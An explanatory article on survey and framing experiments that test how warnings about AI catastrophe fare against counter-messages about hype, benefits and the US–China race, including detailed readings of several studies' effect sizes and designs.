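# Competing messages about AI: how safety warnings fare against claims of hype, benefits and the race with China

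## What happens when people hear both sides: the question and how it is tested

Some scientists, company heads and campaigners warn that artificial intelligence (AI) could kill people on a vast scale or escape human control. Others answer that these warnings exaggerate the danger, that AI will do more good than harm, or that a country that slows down will lose to its rivals. Anyone who follows the news can easily hear more than one of these messages. Social scientists and pollsters try to find out what people think after hearing competing messages, which is harder than measuring how they respond to a single one.

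Two messages from September 2026 illustrate the problem. *Will regulating AI let China get ahead*, a Washington Post explainer (Phillips, 2026), described mounting concern that humans might be unable to control AI and that it "could even wipe out humanity". On September 13, Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, rejected an emergency halt to AI development on CNN. "We cannot put a moratorium on this because China will overlap us," he said (Fox News, *Mike Johnson rejects AI moratorium, warns China could win AI race*, 2026).

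A person who reads both messages might want strict rules, or might decide that the United States cannot risk them. The messages might also offset each other and leave that person's opinion unchanged. If a warning shifts opinion a good deal among people who read it alone, but hardly at all among people who also read a reply, campaigners who tested only the warning would badly overestimate how much it can help them.

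### The warning and its counter-messages

In research on public opinion, a frame is a way of presenting an issue that stresses some considerations over others. For example, AI can be framed as a danger or as a matter of national rivalry. A catastrophe warning is a message that advanced AI could cause mass death, loss of human control or human extinction. A counter-message is meant to weaken a safety warning or the case for regulation.

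Johnson's remark is an example of the race argument, the counter-message that slowing or regulating AI would let China take the lead. Moriarty (2026), in *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*, reported that David Sacks, the former White House "AI czar", believes the United States is only six to nine months ahead and could lose that lead if it overregulates AI.

The hype argument is the counter-message that people exaggerate AI's powers and therefore its dangers. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, made this argument to Christopher Mims of The Wall Street Journal in October 2024. He called the idea that AI threatens humanity "complete B.S." and said the AI systems of the day were less intelligent than a cat.

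The benefits argument is that AI's gains outweigh its risks. The investor Marc Andreessen made an extreme version of it in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), arguing that slowing AI down would lead to deaths that AI could have prevented.

These arguments conflict with a catastrophe warning in different ways. Anyone persuaded by LeCun has to reject the warning, since he denies the danger it describes. Someone persuaded by the race argument can still believe the whole warning. They can think that AI might kill everyone and also that, if one country stopped, another would just develop the technology instead. The benefits argument is in between, because a reader can accept that the risk is real and still think it worth taking. So a race argument could reduce support for regulation without reducing fear of AI, while a hype argument ought to reduce both. Researchers who ask only about worry,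 or only about policy, will miss some of these effects.

Real speakers also mix the messages. Amy Kremer, a member of the Republican National Committee who chairs a group called Humans First, told Fox News that she wanted both guardrails to protect Americans and assurance that China does not win. In *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, written for the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, Qi (2026) reported that Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, had asked AI companies to slow the rate of advancement for the sake of safety. Qi nevertheless read Amodei's letter as an effort to protect the American lead. That reading is partisan, since it comes from one side of the rivalry, but it illustrates how a statement can carry both a warning and a race argument. Brookings' *Can we slow down AI without losing to China?* (2026), by Thomas Wright, Elham Tabassi and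 Kyle Chan, treats safety and the race with China as a single problem.

### Four groups and three effects

Participants in a study have one-sided exposure if they see only the warning or only the counter-message, and two-sided exposure if they see both. To measure the effect of two-sided exposure, a researcher would ideally assign participants at random to four groups. One group reads the warning, another reads the counter-message, a third reads both, and a control group reads neither, which provides a baseline for comparison. Everyone then answers the same questions. Random assignment means the groups differ at the outset only by chance, so if their answers differ by more than chance would explain, the researcher can attribute the difference to the messages.

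The design yields three effects, each a difference from the control group:

- W = opinion in the warning group minus opinion in the control group
- C = opinion in the counter-message group minus opinion in the control group
- B = opinion in the group that read both minus opinion in the control group

Suppose, as an invented example, that a survey asks whether the government should require safety tests before a company releases a powerful AI system. In the control group, 50% say yes, compared with 60% of people who read only a catastrophe warning and 44% of people who read only a race argument. The warning's effect, W, is then 60 − 50 = +10 percentage points, and the race argument's effect, C, is 44 − 50 = −6. The table gives the main possible results for the group that read both.

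| Result | Rule | B in the example | Support among people who read both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation | B near 0 | 0 | 50% |
| Addition | B = W + C | +4 | 54% |
| Averaging | B = (W + C)/2 | +2 | 52% |
| The warning dominates | B near W | +10 | 60% |
| The race argument dominates | B near C | −6 | 44% |

Under cancellation, people who read both messages end up with about the same opinions as the control group. Under addition, each message has the same effect as it would alone, so opinion shifts toward the stronger one by the difference between the two effects. Under averaging, opinion ends up halfway between where each message alone would have moved it. B can also fall outside the range from C to W. For example, if 63% of the people who read both messages wanted safety tests, the race argument would have backfired, because adding it to the warning would have raised support for the tests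 it was meant to discourage.

If the warning raised support by ten points and the race argument lowered it by ten, then addition, averaging and cancellation would all predict a B of zero. Researchers can tell them apart only when W and C differ in size.

Even then, the gaps are small compared with the sampling error in a typical survey. With 500 people in each group, the 95% margin of error on a difference between two groups is about six points, so a researcher could not distinguish the 54% that addition predicts from the 50% that cancellation predicts. An 80% chance of detecting that four-point gap would require about 2,450 people in each group, or nearly 10,000 in all. Finding "no significant effect" among people who read both messages is therefore weak evidence of cancellation unless the study was very large.

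An average can also hide changes in opinion. If hearing both sides moves half the participants toward regulation and the other half equally far away from it, B will be zero even though everyone has changed position. The order of the messages may matter too, because the last one is freshest in people's minds when they answer. Careful researchers randomize the order, or at least report it.

### What earlier research on other issues led people to expect

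Political scientists studied what happens when people hear both sides of an issue long before anyone asked the question about AI. For years, most framing experiments showed each participant only one side's framing, and many readers took the results to mean that politicians could shift public opinion more or less at will. Paul Sniderman and Sean Theriault challenged that conclusion in *The Structure of Political Argument and the Logic of Issue Framing* (2004). They pointed out that in a democracy the other side responds, and ran survey experiments in which some respondents heard both sides.

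One experiment concerned government spending on the poor. Some respondents heard that the spending would give poor people a chance to get ahead, some heard that it would mean higher taxes, and some heard both. Another experiment asked whether to let an extremist group hold a rally, setting free speech against the risk of violence. Respondents who heard only one side moved toward it, including some whose general outlook favored the other. Those who heard both sides tended to take the one that fitted the principles they already held.

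On average, then, the frames largely offset each other. But Sniderman and Theriault went further, arguing that hearing both sides helped people connect the issue to their own values, so their answers matched their ideology more closely with two frames than with one. It is hard to guess from this whether the same would happen with AI. Liberals and conservatives can draw on decades of argument about welfare spending, but it is much less clear which existing principle someone would use to weigh human extinction against losing a technological race.

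In *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies* (2007), Dennis Chong and James Druckman asked what happens when competing frames differ in quality. They ran experiments with adults and college students on two issues, a proposal to limit urban growth and a hate group's request to hold a rally. Beforehand, they had other people rate how persuasive various frames were and used the ratings to sort the frames into strong and weak.

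For urban growth, the strong frame in favor was preserving open space, and the strong frame against was the economic cost, including higher housing prices. The weak frame in favor was that denser development builds community, and the weak frame against was that voters aren't competent to decide such a technical matter. Chong and Druckman randomly assigned participants to 17 conditions, including a control group. In the other 16, participants heard frames alone or in combination, with some frames repeated, so that the researchers could separate the effect of a frame's strength from the effect of repetition.

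A frame's strength mattered more than its repetition. When two strong frames opposed each other, participants ended up between the positions that each frame produced alone, similar to what Sniderman and Theriault had found. When a strong frame opposed a weak one, the strong frame had more influence, even when participants heard the weak one more often. In some conditions the weak frame backfired, and participants who saw it alongside a strong opposing frame moved further toward the strong side than those who saw only the strong frame.

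Chong and Druckman explained this by how people evaluate considerations. A frame can influence people only if they understand the consideration it stresses and have it in mind. People who hear a single frame may answer based on what they just read, without evaluating it further. People who hear opposing frames have a motive to also ask whether each consideration is a good reason for the conclusion. A strong frame remains persuasive under this scrutiny, but a weak one can be so obviously weak that its side seems short of arguments.

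Applied to AI, this would mean that neither the catastrophe warning nor its counter-messages have a fixed advantage, and that a weak reply could make the warning more persuasive. But Chong and Druckman called a frame strong because a separate group of people had found it persuasive, so the finding that strong frames beat weak ones is partly built into the definition. We can't tell from that definition whether "China will win" is a strong frame without testing the wording, and the answer may change with events.

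Later work supports the broad claim that competition shrinks framing effects. In *Real, but Limited*, Amsalem and Zoizner combined the results of 138 political framing experiments. Overall, frames had medium-sized effects on attitudes and emotions and negligible effects on behavior. In the more realistic studies, where frames competed, the effects were small. That small average could arise because opposing frames nearly cancelled out in every experiment, or because one side won some contests and lost others.

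### A climate experiment with a denial message

Climate change is a closer parallel to AI safety, since there too people hear expert warnings alongside an organized effort to play them down. In *Examining the Effectiveness of Climate Change Frames* (2016), McCright, Charters and colleagues tested whether popular ways of promoting climate action would still work on people who also read a denial message. In early 2014 they recruited 1,591 American adults through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and gave each one of ten invented news articles.

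The ten articles came from five texts, each used with and without a closing passage of climate change denial. The control text mentioned a recent report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and noted that many groups were urging cuts in greenhouse gas emissions. The other four each added a positive frame, about 300 words on why such cuts would be good for the economy, for national security, for Christian stewardship of creation or for public health. The denial passage summarized the main claims of climate change deniers in 142 words.

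McCright and colleagues first tested whether each frame had convinced participants of its own point. For example, participants rated how emissions policies would affect the economy, from 1 (extremely negative) to 7 (extremely positive). The table shows how much higher their ratings were than the control group's, after adjustment for politics and background.

| Positive frame | Frame alone | Frame followed by denial |
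|---|---|---|
| Economic opportunity | +1.16 | +0.83 |
| National security | +1.00 | +0.66 |
| Christian stewardship | +0.12 | +0.47 |
| Public health | +0.36 | +0.21 |

The economic and national security frames kept roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of their effect. The drop was statistically significant for national security (p = 0.03) and just short of significance for the economy (p = 0.06).

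The public health frame's effect was 0.36 without the denial message and 0.21 with it. Only the first was statistically significant, but the two did not differ significantly from each other (p = 0.35), so the data are just as compatible with denial having had no effect as with denial having cancelled the frame's effect. The stewardship frame seemed to work only when participants also saw the denial message, and only among those who were non-religious. McCright and colleagues suspected that this result was an anomaly of their sample.

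The table gives W and B but not C, because these comparisons did not include the people who read the denial message without a positive frame. Without C, it is impossible to tell whether the effects of the two messages added up or averaged out.

The researchers also measured broader views, such as whether climate change is real and whether the country should cut emissions aggressively. The positive frames barely changed these views, even without an opposing message. The economic frame raised support for emissions cuts, but none of the positive frames changed any other broad view. The denial message did change these views, and the size of the effect depended on the reader's politics.

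In the researchers' statistical model, the effect of denial on support for emissions cuts is −0.76 plus 0.12 for every point on an ideology scale that runs from 1 (extremely conservative) to 7 (extremely liberal). The −0.76 alone doesn't describe any participant, because the scale has no zero. The estimated drop on the seven-point support scale is about 0.64 for an extremely conservative participant, about 0.28 for a moderate and essentially zero for an extremely liberal participant. At the sample's average ideology it is about 0.2. The sample was more liberal than the country, so the effect on the American public was probably somewhat larger.

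The denial message was short and always came last, when it would be freshest in memory. Its average effect was modest and concentrated among conservatives. It weakened the two frames that worked but did not eliminate their effects. It is uncertain how far these results apply to AI. By 2014 most Americans knew which party was skeptical about climate change and could immediately associate the denial message with it. The positive frames also promised benefits, unlike a warning that everyone might die.

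### Polls and debates as substitutes

Researchers have seldom used the full four-group design on AI. One experiment in three countries gave people optimistic, pessimistic and balanced statements about AI. But much of the other evidence comes from polls and public debates in which all participants hear both sides, often with no control group.

The most common poll of this kind uses a forced choice, a question that makes respondents pick between two positions, each usually given with a reason. A pollster might ask whether the government should require safety tests because AI could escape human control, or should leave companies alone because China would otherwise pull ahead. The answers show how opinion divides when people see both reasons, which is useful because voters and legislators often face a similar choice. They do not show that either reason changed anyone's mind. If 60% choose safety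 tests, perhaps 60% would have wanted them anyway. A small change in wording can also make one side sound more reasonable, and a respondent who, like Kremer, wants both guardrails and the lead over China cannot choose both. Pollsters can fix some of these problems by giving different wordings to randomly chosen halves of the sample. The wording then causes the gap between the halves, but that gap is not W, C or B unless one half saw no argument.

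In other surveys, respondents read arguments for and against a policy, rate how convincing each one is, and then give a verdict. This lets people with mixed feelings call both sides convincing, and it shows which arguments appeal to which voters. But the ratings are a poor measure of persuasion. People who already favor regulation tend to find the arguments for it convincing, so a high rating may reflect an opinion they already held. If the survey also asks for an opinion before the arguments, the difference between the two answers approximates B. Researchers still can't tell which argument caused the difference, because every respondent read the same set.

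Public debates in which the audience votes before and after are closer to ordinary political argument than surveys are, because the speakers answer each other directly. A survey usually presents a warning and a counter-message side by side and leaves respondents to work out how they bear on each other. In a debate, the first vote serves as the control group, so the change between votes is again roughly B, but there is no W or C to compare it with.

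Votes taken before and after a debate have considerable drawbacks as a test. People who attend a debate on AI have chosen to be there, and they judge the speakers' skill along with their arguments. Some may misreport their first vote to help their side. The starting split also matters when organizers award victory to the side that gains more votes. If 70% of the audience already agrees with the warning, its defenders have only 30% left to win over, while their opponents can try to win over more than twice as many people.

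## What warnings and reassurances do when each is read alone

A counter-message can cancel a warning's effect only if the warning has one. Since 2020, several research teams have estimated W and C by measuring how much a single alarming or reassuring message about AI changes people's opinions, compared with a control group. The alarming messages range from human extinction to the electricity consumption of search engines, so it matters which kind participants read.

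### Catastrophe headlines and worry about present harms

The largest of these tests of catastrophe warnings grew out of a dispute among people who all consider AI dangerous. A 2023 editorial in *Nature*, which *Big bang, low bar* examines, urged readers to stop "talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". This distraction objection holds that warnings about extinction draw attention away from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions, misinformation and loss of privacy. It is also a counter-message, but someone who accepts it can still think AI is dangerous and want strict rules.

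In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether catastrophe warnings distract individual readers from AI's immediate harms. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The first experiment had 3,000 American participants, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had 4,800 Americans. Nobody took part in more than one experiment, and the samples were balanced for ideology and gender.

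In each experiment, one group read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as an existential risk. A second group read five about present harms, a third read five about AI's benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that the quality of the writing would not differ between groups.

Participants then rated existential risks, present harms and benefits. In Study 1, they rated how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" each outcome. Hoes and Gilardi realized that this question might combine two judgments, so in Study 2 they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be. Study 3 included all three questions. The table shows how much higher or lower the ratings were among people who read the existential-risk headlines than in the control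 group.

| Question | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–10) | – | – | +0.31 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms (1–5) | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms (1–10) | – | – | +0.14 |
| Likelihood of present harms (1–10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
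| Impact of present harms (1–10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The asterisks mark effects that remained statistically significant after adjustment for the number of tests. The adjustment matters because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many tests a few effects will look significant by chance.

The warning worked at least on beliefs, raising the perceived capability of AI to cause an existential catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale in both studies that used it. Distraction from present harms would appear as negative numbers in the last four rows, but only one is negative. In Study 2, people who read the warning rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower, which just missed significance after adjustment (p = 0.051). In the larger Study 3, the difference was slightly positive.

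Study 3 was also large enough for its null results to be informative. The 95% confidence intervals, calculated from its published p-values, rule out a fall of more than about 0.2 points on any of the three ten-point questions about present harms.

Participants also remained more concerned about present harms. In every group in Study 3, they thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so. Yet they rated the impact of the two as about the same if they occurred. Taken literally, this would mean that human extinction matters no more than biased software. Perhaps participants meant only that both would be very bad, in which case these ratings are a poor guide to how they would weigh extinction against anything else.

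### What the experiments leave open about distraction

In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes said that talking about long-term risks does not automatically make people less alert to the problems AI causes now. This summary is suitably careful, because the experiments measured what individuals thought immediately after reading a few headlines, while many critics worry more about institutions.

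Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstructed the distraction objection from articles and interviews. In their version, talk of existential risk has four effects:

- It increases hype and investment in AI.
- Technology executives come to dominate policy discussions while calling for self-regulation.
- AI companies get to frame public discussion around future risks.
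- Political leaders direct their legislation at future AI.

Another premise of the argument is that these effects distract from addressing present harms. None of the four premises is about how much ordinary readers worry, so a survey of readers can't confirm or refute them.

Swoboda and colleagues are unconvinced for other reasons. Investment in generative AI grew almost eightfold between 2022 and 2023, to $25.2 billion, but they argue that the release of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the alarm. Even if warnings did attract investment, some of it could pay for work on present problems. Risto Uuk, a co-author, works for the Future of Life Institute, which called for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems in 2023, so the team is not neutral. Their argument shows that critics have not established cause and effect, but it does not show that warnings have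 no effect on institutions.

Kayser-Bril (2026) still makes the institutional version of the objection in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*. He contrasts the cigarette makers of the 1950s, who answered unwelcome evidence by calling for more research, with AI companies, which he says flood the debate with potential future risks. To test this, researchers would need to look at evidence such as legislative agendas and research grants. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly argues that the Zurich experiments count against a simple form of distraction in individuals but leave open the effects on agenda-setting, funding and regulatory attention.

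### Whether a catastrophe warning changes views on policy

Hoes and Gilardi also asked about AI policy in one study, but their published results focus on beliefs about risks and benefits. Johanna's University of Oxford master's dissertation, *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?* ("x-risk" means existential risk), offers some evidence on policy. It describes an experiment that randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to one of three articles. All three explained that future AI could cause a catastrophe if people misused it or it escaped control. The fearful article covered only the dangers, the hopeful one stressed promising efforts to reduce them, and the mixed one moved from fear to hope.

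The fearful article raised perceived risk the most. Of those who read it, 9% called the existential risk from AI "extremely high", compared with 2% of the control group. The share who called it "extremely low" was a third of the control group's.

All three articles raised support for a federal agency to regulate AI. Support was highest among readers of the hopeful article, but the differences between the articles could be due to chance. Those readers were more likely to think regulation would work, and they found their article more credible. The fearful article had the strongest effect on support for a six-month pause in some AI development.

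The hopeful half of the mixed article told readers that something could be done. It didn't deny the danger or argue against regulation, so reading the article was not the same as hearing both sides. Johanna also warned that the study was "highly imperfect" and tested too many things without robust hypotheses. And since there was only one article for each tone, some other difference between the articles could explain the results. Even so, the study suggests that a full-length catastrophe warning can increase support for regulation as well as fear. That doesn't make extinction the best argument for campaigners to use, since a message can work better than no message but less well than other arguments for regulation, as extinction messages have tended to do in campaign tests.

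### News articles about AI's risks or benefits

In May 2024, one team compared a warning about AI's risks with a message about its benefits, surveying 3,165 Americans whose age, gender, education, region and race matched the census. Everyone read a one-sentence definition of AI. The control group read nothing more, while the other two groups each read one of the two messages as an invented news article of just over 400 words.

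The two articles covered the same topics. On education, for example, the benefits article promised lessons tailored to each student, while the risks article said that students might no longer learn to write and would spend more time with devices than with teachers. The risks article also warned of serious errors, more surveillance and harm from unfeeling robots. It was largely about everyday life, so its effect does not show what an extinction warning would do.

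The risks article had a larger effect than the benefits article. It lowered support for further AI development by 0.67 points on a seven-point scale, while the benefits article raised it by 0.24. Judging by the published p-values, the difference in size is about three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The published text gives the same two numbers for a different question, whether AI's benefits outweigh its risks, which may be a coincidence or a copying error. Even if those numbers are wrong, the same pattern appears in participants' ratings of AI's future impact on jobs, health care, public safety, education and quality of life, which the risks article lowered by 0.80 points and the benefits article raised by 0.40.

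The results on regulation were more lopsided. The risks article raised the importance people gave to federal regulation of AI by 0.21 points (p = 0.008). The benefits article, which described better medicine and more efficient work, made people keener on AI but did not measurably reduce the importance they gave to regulation. If that holds more generally, a benefits argument could make the public more optimistic about AI without reducing support for regulation.

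The risks article also made readers less confident, by 0.22 points, that science overcomes problems without creating new ones. They agreed more, by 0.31 points, that scientists should understand all the potential problems before releasing more AI applications. The benefits article changed neither opinion.

The researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on the page with the article, but they could not apply this rule to the control group, which had no article to read. Equally hasty people could therefore remain in the control group, so the groups may have differed in more than what they read. That could distort the estimated effect of each article. It is less likely to explain why the risks article looked so much stronger than the benefits article, since the same rule applied to both.

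### Messages about AI and the environment

Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, compared positive and negative messages about a narrower subject, AI's environmental effects, in a sample of 2,142 Americans. A control group read no message. The other participants each read one of four short texts, which were either positive or negative and were attributed to either a scientist or a news outlet.

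The positive text said that AI could cut energy use in American buildings by about 8% by 2050, or by 40% if combined with energy-efficiency policies and low-carbon power. The negative text said that adding AI to every Google search would use as much electricity a year as Ireland does. The table combines the two messengers and shows the effects in points. The questions about beliefs and regulation used scales from −100 to 100.

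| Question | Negative message | Positive message |
|---|---|---|
| AI's impact on the environment | −29.4 | +20.5 |
| AI's impact on humanity | −10.5 | +1.8 (not significant) |
| Stricter environmental regulation of AI companies | +5.4 | −4.2 (not significant) |
| Subsidies for AI-enabled heating and cooling | −6.3 | +15.4 |
| Expected future use of AI chatbots | −9.3 | −0.6 (not significant) |

The two messages moved opinion on regulation in opposite directions by similar amounts. The control group already favored regulation, averaging about 42. Brodeur and colleagues wrote in their abstract that positive messages lowered support for regulation, but the 4.2-point drop was not statistically significant at the usual 5% level (p = 0.069).

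The evidence for the negative message's effect is not strong either. The researchers used one-sided tests, which look for a change only in the predicted direction, and got a p-value of 0.027 for the 5.4-point rise. The more common two-sided test would give about 0.054, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance. The two effects differ in size by 1.2 points, far less than the margin of error for that difference, so this experiment cannot show which message influences support for regulation more.

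Both messages changed beliefs much more than they changed views on regulation. The negative message lowered ratings of AI's environmental impact by 29 points but raised support for stricter rules by only about five points. The May 2024 experiment found a similar gap, with a 0.80-point change in beliefs about AI's impact and a 0.21-point change in views on regulation. A campaigner who measured only beliefs would overestimate how much a message could increase support for a bill.

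Neither message was stronger on every question in the table. The negative message also affected opinions about humanity's future and chatbots, while the positive message had more than twice as much influence on opinions about subsidies. Brodeur and colleagues offered a plausible explanation: the positive text was about saving energy in buildings, which the subsidies would pay for, while the negative text was about AI in general. A message's apparent strength depends partly on how closely the question matches its subject.

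It hardly mattered whether a message came from a scientist or a journalist. The only significant difference was in people's preference for AI-enabled fridges, where the positive message worked better coming from a scientist.

### Which moves people more, and why that does not settle the contest

Earlier evidence gave less reason to think that either kind of message had much effect. Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021), in *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, surveyed 1,936 American adults in March 2020. Some participants read a sentence about AI's potential to improve lives and solve many of the world's problems. Others read that AI brings many dangers and "could spell the end of humanity". On a scale of support for AI from 0 to 4, the control group averaged 2.50, the optimistic group 2.59 and the pessimistic group 2.41. The optimistic and pessimistic groups differed significantly from each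 other, but neither differed significantly from the control group.

The later experiments used longer messages and mostly found larger effects. They suggest that warnings change general attitudes toward AI more than reassurances do. Warnings may also have more effect on support for regulation, but there is less evidence for this. The May 2024 risks article raised support for regulation and the benefits article did not lower it, but in the environmental experiment the two effects were too similar to tell which was larger. The Zurich experiments do not help with this comparison because their main published estimates cover only the existential-risk headlines, not the benefits headlines.

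The apparent advantage of warnings could also come from the particular texts. Chong and Druckman had tried to establish beforehand that their frames were equally persuasive, but nobody did this for the positive and negative texts in these studies. All the reassurances were versions of the benefits argument. None of these researchers tested the hype or race arguments, which might be more effective against regulation than promises of better health care.

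Knowing the effect of each message alone is also not enough to predict the effect of reading both. When the May 2024 experiment measured support for AI development, W was −0.67 and C was +0.24. People who read both articles should end up 0.43 points below the control group if the effects add up, about 0.22 points below it if they average out, and level with it if they cancel out. The experiment had no group that read both articles, so its data cannot distinguish between these possibilities. The Zurich and environmental experiments had no such group either.

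Bingaman and colleagues did include a group that read both sentences, in random order. Support among these 473 people averaged 2.55, close to the control group's 2.50, and the order made no significant difference. The two sentences appear to have cancelled out, which fits either adding their effects or averaging them. The optimistic sentence alone had raised support by 0.09 points and the pessimistic one had lowered it by 0.09, so both methods would predict nearly the same result.

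## Two early experiments on the race with China: the public in 2018 and state legislators in 2021

Two research teams tested versions of the race argument before OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. One presented it to a sample of the American public in 2018, and the other emailed it to state legislators in 2021.

### Three articles about an arms race

Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, reported a survey of 2,000 American adults that the polling firm YouGov conducted in June 2018. They registered their analysis in advance. Both worked at the Center for the Governance of AI, then part of the University of Oxford.

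In one part of the survey, every respondent first read that leading analysts believed an "AI arms race" was beginning. The United States and China, it said, were investing billions of dollars in AI for surveillance, autonomous weapons, cyber operations, propaganda and military command. A control group of 510 people read nothing more. Three other groups of about 500 people, chosen at random, each went on to read one short article:

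- The nationalism article reported that some military and technology leaders wanted the government to spend much more on AI to stay ahead of China. It quoted a leaked memo by a National Security Council official, who compared China's efforts to the Manhattan Project.
- The Musk article warned that the two countries might rush to deploy military AI that they could not fully understand or control, and that this could cause a catastrophic accident involving nuclear weapons. It ended with Elon Musk calling national competition for AI superiority the "most likely cause of World War Three".
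- The Hawking article repeated the same warning word for word but ended with the physicist Stephen Hawking. He said that AI could be "the worst event in the history of our civilization" unless people learned to avoid the risks, and that researchers could create AI for the good of the world if they managed it properly.

The last two articles were catastrophe warnings, since they described a loss of control that could lead to nuclear war. But in both, the danger came from two governments racing each other rather than from an AI system pursuing its own goals.

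Respondents then rated two statements, in random order, from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree). One was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, "even if doing so may exacerbate the arms race". The other was that the United States should try hard to cooperate with China, for example through joint research and common safety standards, so that both countries could avoid the dangers of an arms race, even if this meant losing some American advantages.

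Each statement included a downside of the position it described, which many polls leave out, so people who agreed with either one had at least just read what they might have to give up.

### What the 27% fall means

Only the Musk article clearly changed opinion, and only on military investment. The Center for the Governance of AI's chapter on this experiment, *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, describes the change as a 27% decrease in agreement. This does not mean that agreement fell by 27 percentage points or by 0.27 points on the rating scale.

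The table shows the answers published in the Center for the Governance of AI's *Appendix B*, weighted to represent American adults. The averages are calculated from those answers and, following *Appendix A*, count "don't know" as the average answer across all groups.

| Group | Invest: agree | Invest: disagree | Invest: average | Cooperate: agree | Cooperate: disagree | Cooperate: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
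| Control | 49% | 14% | 0.61 | 49% | 16% | 0.55 |
| Nationalism article | 48% | 17% | 0.54 | 46% | 19% | 0.46 |
| Musk article | 46% | 20% | 0.45 | 50% | 16% | 0.61 |
| Hawking article | 50% | 13% | 0.60 | 51% | 15% | 0.60 |

Average support for military investment was 0.61 in the control group and 0.45 among people who read the Musk article. Before rounding, the difference is about 0.17 points, which is 27% of the control group's average. But that percentage depends on which answer is scored as zero. If the researchers had numbered the five answers from 1 to 5, the averages would have been 3.61 and 3.45, and the same change would have been a fall of less than 5%.

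Agreement fell by about three percentage points and disagreement rose by about six. Zhang and Dafoe's summary, that the article "slightly decreases support", describes the size of the effect better than the 27% figure does.

The evidence for even this small effect is not very strong. A rough calculation from the published answers puts the 95% margin of error at about 0.14 points, so the true effect could be anywhere from almost nothing to 0.3 points. Testing three articles on two statements also gave six chances to find an effect. If no article had any effect and the six tests were independent, the chance that at least one would look significant would be about one in four.

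### Why Musk and not Hawking

The Musk and Hawking articles contained the same warning, so the difference in their effects must come from the quotations or from chance. Musk blamed competition between nations, and the statement about military investment asked people to support that competition. Hawking blamed no one, and his closing words about managing AI well could suggest that the United States should build it carefully before someone else builds it badly. Some readers may also have trusted one man more than the other. The experiment can't separate these explanations because the speaker and the words changed together.

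Other evidence suggests that fear of AI alone does not turn people against military AI. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries and found that those who saw more risk in AI tended to support its military use more, which the researchers had not expected. This correlation may not be causal, since people who think AI is very powerful may find it both more dangerous and more useful in a war. Still, it fits the idea that a warning weakens support for racing only if it connects the danger to the race.

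The nationalism article had no detectable effect on responses to either statement. Support for military investment was slightly lower among people who read it than in the control group, and the margin of error makes an increase of more than about 0.1 points unlikely. For cooperation with China, the margin of error includes a fall in support of about 0.2 points.

The article may have told people little that they didn't already believe, since many Americans already saw China as a serious competitor. Elsewhere in the survey, Zhang and Dafoe asked a random half of respondents to rate American AI research and the other half to rate China's. Of those asked about the United States, 46% answered "above average" or "best in the world", compared with 53% of those asked about China.

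### Wanting both investment and cooperation

On average, respondents mildly agreed with both statements. Their support for military investment was almost unrelated to their support for cooperation with China. The correlation between the two was −0.05, where −1 would mean that the more someone favored investment, the less they favored cooperation, and 0 would mean no such relationship.

Most respondents evidently did not see these two policies as rivals, though politicians often present them that way. Someone can want both a strong military and agreements that make a war less likely, as many people did about nuclear weapons during the Cold War. On average, respondents gave the two countries a 48% chance of being able to cooperate on making AI safe and aligned with human values, the highest of the five areas they considered.

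A forced choice between investment and cooperation would have hidden this, because people who wanted both would have had to pick one. The same problem could affect questions in which people must choose between safety rules and the lead over China. Americans care strongly about that lead, according to RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds*.

However, a correlation near zero could also result from two tendencies that offset each other. Some people tend to agree with any statement in a survey, which raises the correlation, while others may have seen the two policies as rivals, which lowers it. The low correlation shows that the sample as a whole did not treat the policies as opposites, but some individuals may have.

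The chapter also reports that 29% of those who favored cooperation favored more military investment, which is hard to reconcile with the rest of the results. About 48% of the whole sample favored investment, so if the 29% were right, roughly two-thirds of the other respondents must have favored it, and the correlation between the two views would be strongly negative. The correlation of −0.05 is more consistent with the published tables.

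Zhang and Dafoe observed that people who read the Musk article were more likely to see the policies as mutually exclusive. In the Center for the Governance of AI's *Appendix C*, the correlation is −0.12 for that group and −0.06 for the control group. With about 500 people in each, a gap that small could easily be due to chance. The idea is still worth testing, because a warning might have more influence on policy if it persuades people that they can't have both military investment and cooperation. The researchers suggested trying opinion pieces or videos that explain how the investment could make cooperation less likely.

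### A control group that had already heard about the race

The shared opening makes the results harder to interpret. Everyone read that an arms race with China was beginning, so even the control group saw the frame that the experiment was about. The Musk and Hawking articles were in effect replies to the opening, since they took the race as given and explained why it was dangerous.

The experiment compared people who read about the race and then a warning with people who read only about the race. This comparison is closer to B − C, the difference a warning makes to people who have already seen a race message. That difference is useful to campaigners because nearly everyone they reach has heard of the rivalry with China. But the experiment cannot give W, C or B separately, so it cannot show whether the Musk article cancelled the effect of the opening.

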